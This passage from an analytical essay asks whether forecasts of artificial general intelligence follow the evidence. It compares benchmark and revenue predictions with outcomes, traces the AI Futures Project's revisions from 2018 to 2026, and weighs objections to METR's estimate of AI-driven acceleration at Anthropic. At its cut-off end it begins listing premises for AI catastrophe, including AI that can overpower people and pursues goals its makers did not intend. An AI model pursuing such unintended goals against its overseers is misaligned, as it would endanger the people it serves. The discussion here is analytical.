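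The survey's format may still encourage round numbers, because respondents who give dates express them as years from the survey. Adamczewski shows that in 2023 their median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. Someone who likes round numbers could answer "20" in every survey and move the date later each time without noticing. Small changes in survey dates therefore deserve some suspicion, though a habit of giving round numbers is a much less interesting explanation for them than a need to protect a belief.

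### Which patterns would be signs of bias?

The best evidence of bias would be a forecaster who responds to news in only one direction. Carlsmith remembers overhearing someone in 2018 who would become more worried about AI in response to empirical evidence, but less worried only in response to theoretical arguments. A forecaster who treated dates this way would move the AGI date earlier after every impressive model and leave it alone after every disappointing one. This is inconsistent, because if a result would have been evidence for early AGI, its absence must be at least slight evidence against early AGI.

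A forecast that kept AGI the same number of years away despite strong evidence in either direction would also be suspicious. So would repeated revisions in one direction by the same people on many unrelated questions, though slow learning would be a likelier explanation than emotional attachment. Slow learners who keep moving their AGI dates earlier have been too sceptical, which would be surprising if they were committed to believing in an imminent apocalypse.

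While AGI has not arrived, an unbiased forecaster should expect their forecast date to move gradually later. A large jump in either direction can also be reasonable if the evidence is strong enough. A reversal does not show that anyone is making excuses, since evidence for an earlier date can be followed by evidence for a later one.

Excitement or the influence of friends, and not only evidence, could also move a forecast earlier. In the example above, moving from 2061 to 2041 is justified only if the forecaster has seen something three times as likely under the early hypothesis as under the alternative. Whether AGI forecasters saw such evidence after 2020 depends on what AI systems learned to do and how much that differed from what people had expected.

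## Did AI progress faster than forecasters expected?

People easily misremember what they expected of AI, so the fairest way to tell whether its progress surprised them is to check written forecasts that gave a number and a deadline. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2019. AI systems have mostly scored higher on tests than forecasters predicted, but forecasts about the economy have a more mixed record.

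### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest to predict scores on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to compare AI systems. MATH consists of mathematics problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions at school, university and professional level. The other two tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos and classify pictures altered to fool them. Professional forecasters competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each benchmark.

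When the forecasts were made, the best system scored 6.9% on MATH, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the best score by then was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on video, but somewhat slower on altered pictures.

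The forecasters had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they were even that optimistic.

He considers whether the forecasters were just bad at forecasting. They were a little unlucky, because Google published the 50.3% MATH result on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, they would have looked better, but they would still have been wrong by years about when AI would reach that level. The contest website also limited how wide a range they could give. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought this limit might explain why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% range. But he thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

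Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record. Samotsvety used software without the limit and still gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be higher than 50.3% even by 2026. The surprise was therefore real. At least one person now associated with short timelines also has a published record of underestimating AI.

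Steinhardt thinks that most AI researchers would have done worse than the forecasters. He had no recorded forecasts to check this against, but at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he says that he too underestimated progress and began to register his own forecasts for that reason. Participants in a larger tournament in 2022 also underestimated progress on both benchmarks, and superforecasters were the furthest off, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

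### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd scored a newer set of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did over the previous 18 months. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and he chose which forecasts to score. But many of those forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which published its figures at the time.

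*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys. One question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. The best AI score was 19% when the panel answered in summer 2025. Later surveys included questions about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, and about the time horizon that the evaluator METR measures. An 80% time horizon of two hours means that an AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

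| Measure | Who forecast it | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts, summer 2025 | 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | The public, summer 2025 | 27% by end of 2025, 38% by end of 2027 | 40% by end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems) | Experts, late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
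| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts, spring 2026 | 3 hours 24 minutes by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 3 hours 30 minutes by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The clearest miss was on FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more by the end of 2030, and it passed that level four years early. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most, but AI exceeded his forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 a year ahead of time.

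A score from September 2026 is not strictly comparable with a forecast from 2025, because the benchmark changed in between. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, released a new version in June 2026 after correcting errors in 42% of the problems. But AI had already scored 40% before the correction, more than the public expected by the end of 2027.

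The programming result is less solid than it looks. The panel answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level that the median expert expected in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025. A commenter on the institute's report notes that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had solved three different problems between them. With so few problems, a modest improvement can raise the score sharply, but both scores are well above the experts' 14%.

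By May 2026, AI had nearly reached the time horizon that experts forecast for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April, and that before it closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This beat the public's end-of-year forecast of three hours but not those of the experts or superforecasters, though Todd counts it as beating what most people expected. The experts and superforecasters had expected only about two hours of improvement over the rest of 2026, and most of it came in under three weeks.

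Revenue is a useful check on the benchmarks, because a company can't increase it just by training a model to pass a test. It grew faster than even the scenario projected in *AI 2027*, in which the largest AI company had annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion that month. Forecasters can also overcorrect. Todd expected the leading companies to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, but now thinks that may be too high.

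Many of these misses probably happened because progress sped up after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two trends. A forecaster who missed this one change would have been wrong about several benchmarks at once, and shouldn't count each as a separate surprise.

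### Solving an open mathematical problem

The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of researchers, with its median forecast of about 2054, covered feats such as solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

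The researchers' median of 2054 still allowed for an earlier solution. For example, a forecaster who gave AI the same chance of success every year, and a 50% chance by 2054, would have put the chance of a solution by September 2026 at about 4%.

The expert panel was less pessimistic in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives its median chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 below 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". A single 10% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, since one in ten such events should, but it is harder to excuse when the same people's forecasts for FrontierMath were also far too low.

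The panel's question counts help from AI as substantial only if most of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without the AI. The Clay Institute must also report the solution. As Todd points out, formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years, so a panellist who bet against a solution by 2027 may still win under the rules.

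Even people who followed AI closely in 2026 were surprised by its progress. In February a small play-money market, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, gave a 4% chance that a model would score 90% or more on FrontierMath's hardest problems by the end of the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, reached by September.

Murphy and colleagues also published the panellists' reasons, so readers can see which arguments failed. One mathematician thought that large language models (LLMs) only replicate patterns in language, and was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math". Other panellists thought that the fastest progress was over, or that AI companies lacked good mathematical data or weren't focused on mathematics. Those who made high forecasts often had a simpler argument: they expected FrontierMath scores to rise much as MATH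 scores had, from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024.

### People who already expected fast progress

Critics who see AI risk belief as a failed prophecy focus mainly on people who expect AGI soon and fear it. A survey by the group AI Digest happened to reach many of them. It collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

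Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasters' median predictions with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, was also almost exactly right. Forecasts were too low for a test of ordinary computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and a cybersecurity test (62%, 82%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix bugs in real software (88%, 80.9%). Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 were about as accurate as the others.

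These results count against the idea that such people ignore evidence, because forecasters who did would be unlikely to predict the scores so well. If wanting AGI to arrive soon had distorted their judgment, they should have overestimated progress more often than they did. But their accuracy also makes it harder to justify moving their AGI dates much earlier because of the 2025 benchmarks, since the scores were roughly what they expected.

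The forecasters did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

By early 2026, AI was improving faster than some of these better-prepared forecasters expected. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers software engineering (SWE). Its writer doubled their estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. By Bayes' rule, this requires evidence roughly 2.3 times as likely if automation is coming by then as if it isn't.

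The writer cites several new models in a row that were better than expected, some of which had completed software projects that would take a person months. The writer had earlier published a prediction that AI's time horizon would be about four times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, but now puts the difference at about twenty times. The post also lists evidence for later dates, mainly that AI still shows poor judgment in many areas and is improving more slowly there. A forecaster looking only for reasons to expect AGI sooner would not have needed to include that evidence.

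### Forecasts that ran ahead

The most obvious overestimates of AI progress came from the heads of AI companies. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Yet in April 2026 the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was still only an hour and a half, and many people can complete longer tasks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would do 90% of American coding within six months, a forecast one panellist called "a fantastic dud".

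Todd thinks the company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because what they expected within six months generally happened within six to 18 months. That understates the error in the slowest cases, which took three times as long as expected. If the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, AGI predicted within three years might take nine, although nobody knows whether it does.

Some of the boldest forecasts by AI company leaders have not yet reached their deadlines. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and in May 2025 that it could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

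Todd says that AI had no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, and that most forecasters had expected this. The median expert on the panel predicted that the number of white-collar jobs in America would grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% on the recent trend. That would be a noticeable slowdown, though much milder than what Amodei and Musk described.

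AI may already be affecting the hiring of junior staff. When the panel considered the question in late 2025, people with a year's experience or less made up 7% of new hires at 15 leading technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some panellists attributed the drop to AI and others to the wider economy.

An older set of forecasts shows a similar split between test scores and other measures. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but by an amount small enough to be chance.

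Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Epoch's review of the 2025 survey, remarked that AI becomes more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. The GDP and employment figures fit this well, but the revenue figures don't, since customers were paying for AI sooner than either group expected. A likely explanation is that companies can find AI worth buying long before they reorganise their work enough to affect national statistics.

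### What benchmarks can't show

Benchmark problems are usually tidier than real work. Epoch points out that RE-Bench tasks give quick feedback and rarely involve doing several things at once, whereas AI research at a company can involve millions of lines of code. The Redwood post likewise says that AI does best when it can easily test its work and keep fixing mistakes, and that it struggles to decide which ideas are worth trying.

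AI companies also know which benchmarks people watch. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and some people's job is to raise the score. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in its hardest tier, with their solutions. There was little sign that this access had helped. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch had kept back (25%) at least once, compared with three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%).

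A score can also depend on the test setup. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup. A forecast of 70% would have been too high or far too low, depending on which score counted.

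In mathematics, at least, results on the benchmark were a good guide to later progress. Todd had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. But in the same year, AI mastered the first kind and began solving famous problems of the second kind.

Forecasters have not agreed on how to turn a benchmark score into an AGI date. Epoch gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree more about how well benchmarks reflect progress towards AGI than about how fast the scores will rise. If Erdil expects high scores whether AGI is near or far, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for him and he has little reason to change his date. For Lifland, the same scores may be strong evidence, and both can be reasoning correctly from their own views of benchmarks.

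### Did sceptics accept the results?

Many of the surprised forecasters had doubted that AI would improve so fast. A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 post remembered him arguing at meetings that AGI was 80 years away, and Steinhardt said that progress had exceeded his expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. Its superforecasters started with lower expectations than the experts and later raised them more.

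In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted AI's advance in mathematics. Marcus, a prominent critic, called the forecast "pure fantasy". His dismissal makes the later results more useful as evidence, since it shows that he didn't expect them.

A sceptic can accept all these results and still expect AGI to be far off. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert forecast AGI for 2050, after AI had already beaten the forecasts for programming and was well ahead of those for FrontierMath. People who publicly doubted that AI would quickly transform the economy have also been right so far.

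## Did forecasters move their dates later when progress seemed slow?

Most of the surprises after 2020 pointed towards earlier dates, so they don't show how people who fear AI respond when progress seems slow. The AI Futures Project provides the best-documented test case. Its members think AI companies are not on track to control the systems they are building, and they want a pause, so they are among the people whose belief the critics set out to explain. They also publish their forecast dates and their reasons for changing them.

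### Two forecasters since 2018

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who led the work on *AI 2027*, have the longest records. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's median dates for AGI. The project now defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

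| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

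The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a shift of about a year and a half for both men, and the last row applies that shift.

The early figures are rough. Lifland, who compiled the list, inferred Kokotajlo's first two medians from the chance Kokotajlo gave to human-level AI by 2040, which was 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020. Lifland's own figure for 2021 was for "transformative" AI. The table leaves out Kokotajlo's November 2020 forecast of a 50% chance by 2030 of a "point of no return", the moment when people can no longer change the outcome, which could come before AGI.

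Lifland gives both evidence and social influence as reasons for moving his date earlier. In 2022 he moved it ten years earlier after he and other forecasters badly underestimated AI's scores on MATH and MMLU. In December 2024 he moved it three years earlier, partly because AI did better than he expected on machine-learning research problems. But he thinks a change before that, from 2038 to 2035, came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. The dissonance reading depends on this kind of social influence. In 2021, however, he had discounted short timelines because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased towards them.

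### The delay of 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes how AI might progress until the end of 2027. It has one ending in which people slow AI development and another in which they race ahead.

Kokotajlo had already moved his median from 2027 to 2028 that February, when 2027 was still two years away. He credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between good benchmark scores and real work. He said that events such as the "pretraining slowdown", meaning smaller gains from training ever larger models, had probably also shaped his intuitions.

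Both men kept moving their dates later after the scenario appeared. In July, Lifland went from 2031 to 2033 because of corrections to the project's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In August, Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. By November he said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now told people "around 2030". Lifland moved to 2035 that month because of early results from a new model.

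The project published that model in December as the *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its forecast for full coding automation was at least three years later than those of the models behind *AI 2027*. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median AGI forecast about two and a half years later, and Lifland moved his about three and a half years later.

The passage of time explains only nine months of this change, since that is how far the date would have moved for a forecaster who gives AGI the same chance every year and learns nothing new. Some of the rest was a response to slow progress, but a good deal of it came from repairing and rebuilding a model. The change therefore fits the evidence-tracking reading only loosely, because the two men were reacting to better arguments as well as to what AI systems did.

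Still, the prophets in the historical cases set later dates after the old ones had passed, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland gave up dates that were still years away.

### How other people read the delay

Marcus took the delay as a refutation of the idea that AGI was near. He wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not come this decade. He also said that it was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was", and that America had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a myth. He had called *AI 2027* a work of fiction when it appeared, and had compared such material to marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic.

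He was barely right about Kokotajlo. A median of around 2030 leaves nearly even odds that AGI arrives within the decade, which is far from "never was". Several newspapers overstated the delay by comparing 2027, the year the scenario's writers had thought most likely, with the new model's median. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to 2030.

The project was partly to blame for this confusion. It admits it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently, and it didn't add the explanatory note to *AI 2027* until November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Marcus also has a point about influence. If officials mistook one possible future for the expected one, as he says they did, a later blog post couldn't do much to correct that mistake.

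Moving the dates later also lost the project some goodwill among its supporters. One reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog post announcing the new model that a delay from 2027 to 2031 was so drastic that it made them lose some trust in the team's forecasting. Kokotajlo told another reader that *AI 2027* was "still basically right", because he expected roughly the same events a few years later. He had published the later dates himself, and a scenario can be right about the order of events but wrong about their speed, so his reply was not necessarily an attempt to rescue a prophecy, though it does sound like one.

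In December 2025, MIT Technology Review published interviews with people who warn about AI risk, under the headline "The AI doomers feel undeterred". Festinger's theory would predict this persistence after a failed prophecy, but no predicted date had passed. Marcus thought the delay discredited the whole outlook, but for someone who fears AGI whenever it comes, two more years mainly mean extra time to prepare.

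### Grading the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated the pace of progress on each measurable prediction and put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

They then applied this slower pace to the rest of the scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. That period was originally due to start 21 months after publication and end 33 months after. At 65% of the pace, it would start 32 months after publication, at the end of 2027, and end in the middle of 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they expected it to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

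They were open about their misses:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software test, reaching 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%.
- A leading AI company was supposed to be worth $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI was worth that only in October.
- They had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research when the scenario began. By the end of 2025 they thought the speed-up had only reached the level at which the scenario started.
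- A graph of AI's time horizon contained an error. Progress had matched the curve the team meant to draw, but was only 66% as fast as the one it published.

Revenue was slightly ahead, since OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion.

People are tempted to grade their own forecasts generously. Lifland and Kokotajlo could have reported a pace of 75% or 84% by averaging over individual predictions, but they thought this method was worse and led with the lower figure. They graded the scenario's descriptions more leniently, judging most of them to be on pace. For example, they called it fairly accurate to say that coding AIs would work like employees who take instructions through Slack or Teams, though they doubted that many people were using them that way.

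With more data, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% by July 2026, and in August the project gave a range of 70–90%.

### Earlier again in 2026

The project's two updates in April and August 2026 are mainly about the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In January, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, Kokotajlo moved his to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his to mid-2030.

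The AI Futures Project gave four reasons. METR's revised measurements of AI's time horizon showed faster growth. Three new models had kept up the fast trend of the previous two years. Both forecasters therefore shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from five and a half months to four for Kokotajlo and four and a half for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also expected that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the task length to one year.

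The last reason is the most open to suspicion of bias because it depends on an impression. If growth is steady, going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. At four months each, skipping them saves just over six months, roughly a third of the year and a half by which his date moved. The other reasons rest more on measurements that other people can check.

The August change was smaller. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder to November 2027 and Lifland's median to January 2030. Both dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland was very uncertain and gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

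Kokotajlo's team had become unhappy with time horizons, since nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. They preferred to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His final date was half a year earlier, partly because the team expects the growth to speed up.

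The starting figure is the weak point. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. With everything else unchanged, a starting figure of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029. A forecaster who wanted an early or a late date could have found a respectable figure to support it. Kokotajlo chose a figure in between.

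### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The largest revision followed a report on 5 November. A small team from METR had spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

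Both numbers are uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the truth were nearer 1.3 or 3. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast used biological anchors, now works at METR but didn't take part in the study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause.

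### The forecast for 2027

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast. They calculated that, if METR was right, AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate (80% of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7).

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. The acceleration was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. Either AI's contribution had grown very quickly, or at least one of the two estimates was poor.

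All the forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his date moved by a year or more. Lifland must have moved much further, because in August he didn't expect even the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, until January 2030.

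Several simple projections supported the change. If the recent pace continued, without AI speeding it up any further, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. Extrapolating the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028. The team also ran its full model with many sets of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

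That last figure deserves the least weight because it comes from the few runs that happened to match METR's estimate, in a model that the team itself says went wrong. The result also depends on METR's central estimate. If progress was only 1.3 times as fast, which METR thought quite possible, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.24 times, and August's model would have much less to explain. The team warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought they were very unlikely to change the conclusion.

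### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were revising their forecasts too quickly.

His first objection is that METR studied only AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that this will quickly produce an AI that can do everything else, because it would need data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on this. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The objection is a strong one against a confident forecast of TED-AI in 2027, though the project's range of 35–65%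 is hardly confident. It does not apply to the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

Tadepalli also thinks METR may have credited AI with the effects of extra computing power. METR ruled out the computing power used to train models as the explanation, but not the computing power researchers use for experiments. According to a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth of experimental computing power would by itself speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic, but reasons that a company whose researchers had become more productive would surely give them more computing power for experiments. This argument is persuasive, and if it is right, AI accounts for less of the acceleration.

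His most interesting argument is about how much faster the researchers would have to work. Cotra had calculated the speedup needed to double overall progress. Part of that progress comes from training on bigger computers, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimated about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported twelve times.

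Tadepalli follows similar reasoning in the opposite direction. He calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic should rather fire 98% of them than give up its best AI. The figure makes sense if extra staff bring diminishing returns, so that working seven times faster is equivalent to having 49 (seven squared) times as many people. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to the swap. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. By the same rule, the latest AI makes them only about 1.3 times faster, and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times faster. He thinks the true effect is a little higher.

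These researchers work at OpenAI rather than Anthropic, and they may not be good at imagining such a trade. But asking people what they would give up is better than asking them for a multiple. The comparison with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, also covers roughly the year that METR studied. Their answers are a good reason to doubt the figure of 1.7, which was the project's biggest single reason for moving its dates.

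Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals' public models, although people thought its internal AI was weaker. If AI's help with research were decisive, catching up should have been difficult. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind internally.

Finally, he calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". This can be checked for the AI Futures Project, which moved its dates later by two and a half to three and a half years in 2025, so its members do respond to discouraging news. But they made those changes in steps over nine months, while in November 2026 Lifland moved his forecast at least two years earlier within five days of a single report. A bias towards alarming news could produce this pattern, but so could the timing of the news, since the discouraging evidence of 2025 arrived gradually.

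Forecasters may also have been slow to learn. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many people who revised their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He shares the project's fear of AI, but worries that some people are now overreacting.

### One team and a wider movement

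The AI Futures Project is a counterexample to the claim that people committed to AI risk never move their dates later unless forced to, but it can't show how common such revisions are. Its members' job is to publish forecasts, and outsiders would notice if they ignored a year of slow progress. Most people who worry about AI haven't published a date that others could check. Other forecasters, including Peter Wildeford, also moved their dates later in 2025, but they forecast in public too.

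Followers may behave differently from the forecasters they read. The reader who lost trust in the project over its delay also wrote that they still felt aligned with short timelines and still expected several of the scenario's developments by 2027. They had learned the date from Kokotajlo and his colleagues, and kept it after the team moved its forecast later. Their reason was that people online thought the latest coding tools were already good enough. One comment can't show what thousands of readers did, but anyone looking for the behaviour Festinger described would do better to study the readers of *AI 2027* than its writers.

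The project's record also contains no real disconfirmation, because none of the AGI medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given since 2018 has passed yet. Nobody knows how they would react if one passed without AGI. A test may come soon, since their latest forecast calls a Superhuman AI Researcher likely by the end of 2027. If that doesn't happen, they could point out that they had assumed no deliberate slowdown, but a slowdown large enough to matter would be hard to hide.

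## Does an earlier AGI date support the belief in catastrophe?

An earlier AGI date only partly supports the belief in catastrophe, which also depends on what AI systems will try to do and whether people can stop them. Someone could have good reasons to move their AGI forecast from 2060 to 2047 and still have learned nothing about whether AGI will be dangerous.

### The premises

Most arguments for AI catastrophe need four premises:

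1. People build AI that is capable enough to overpower them.
2. The AI has goals that its makers didn't intend.
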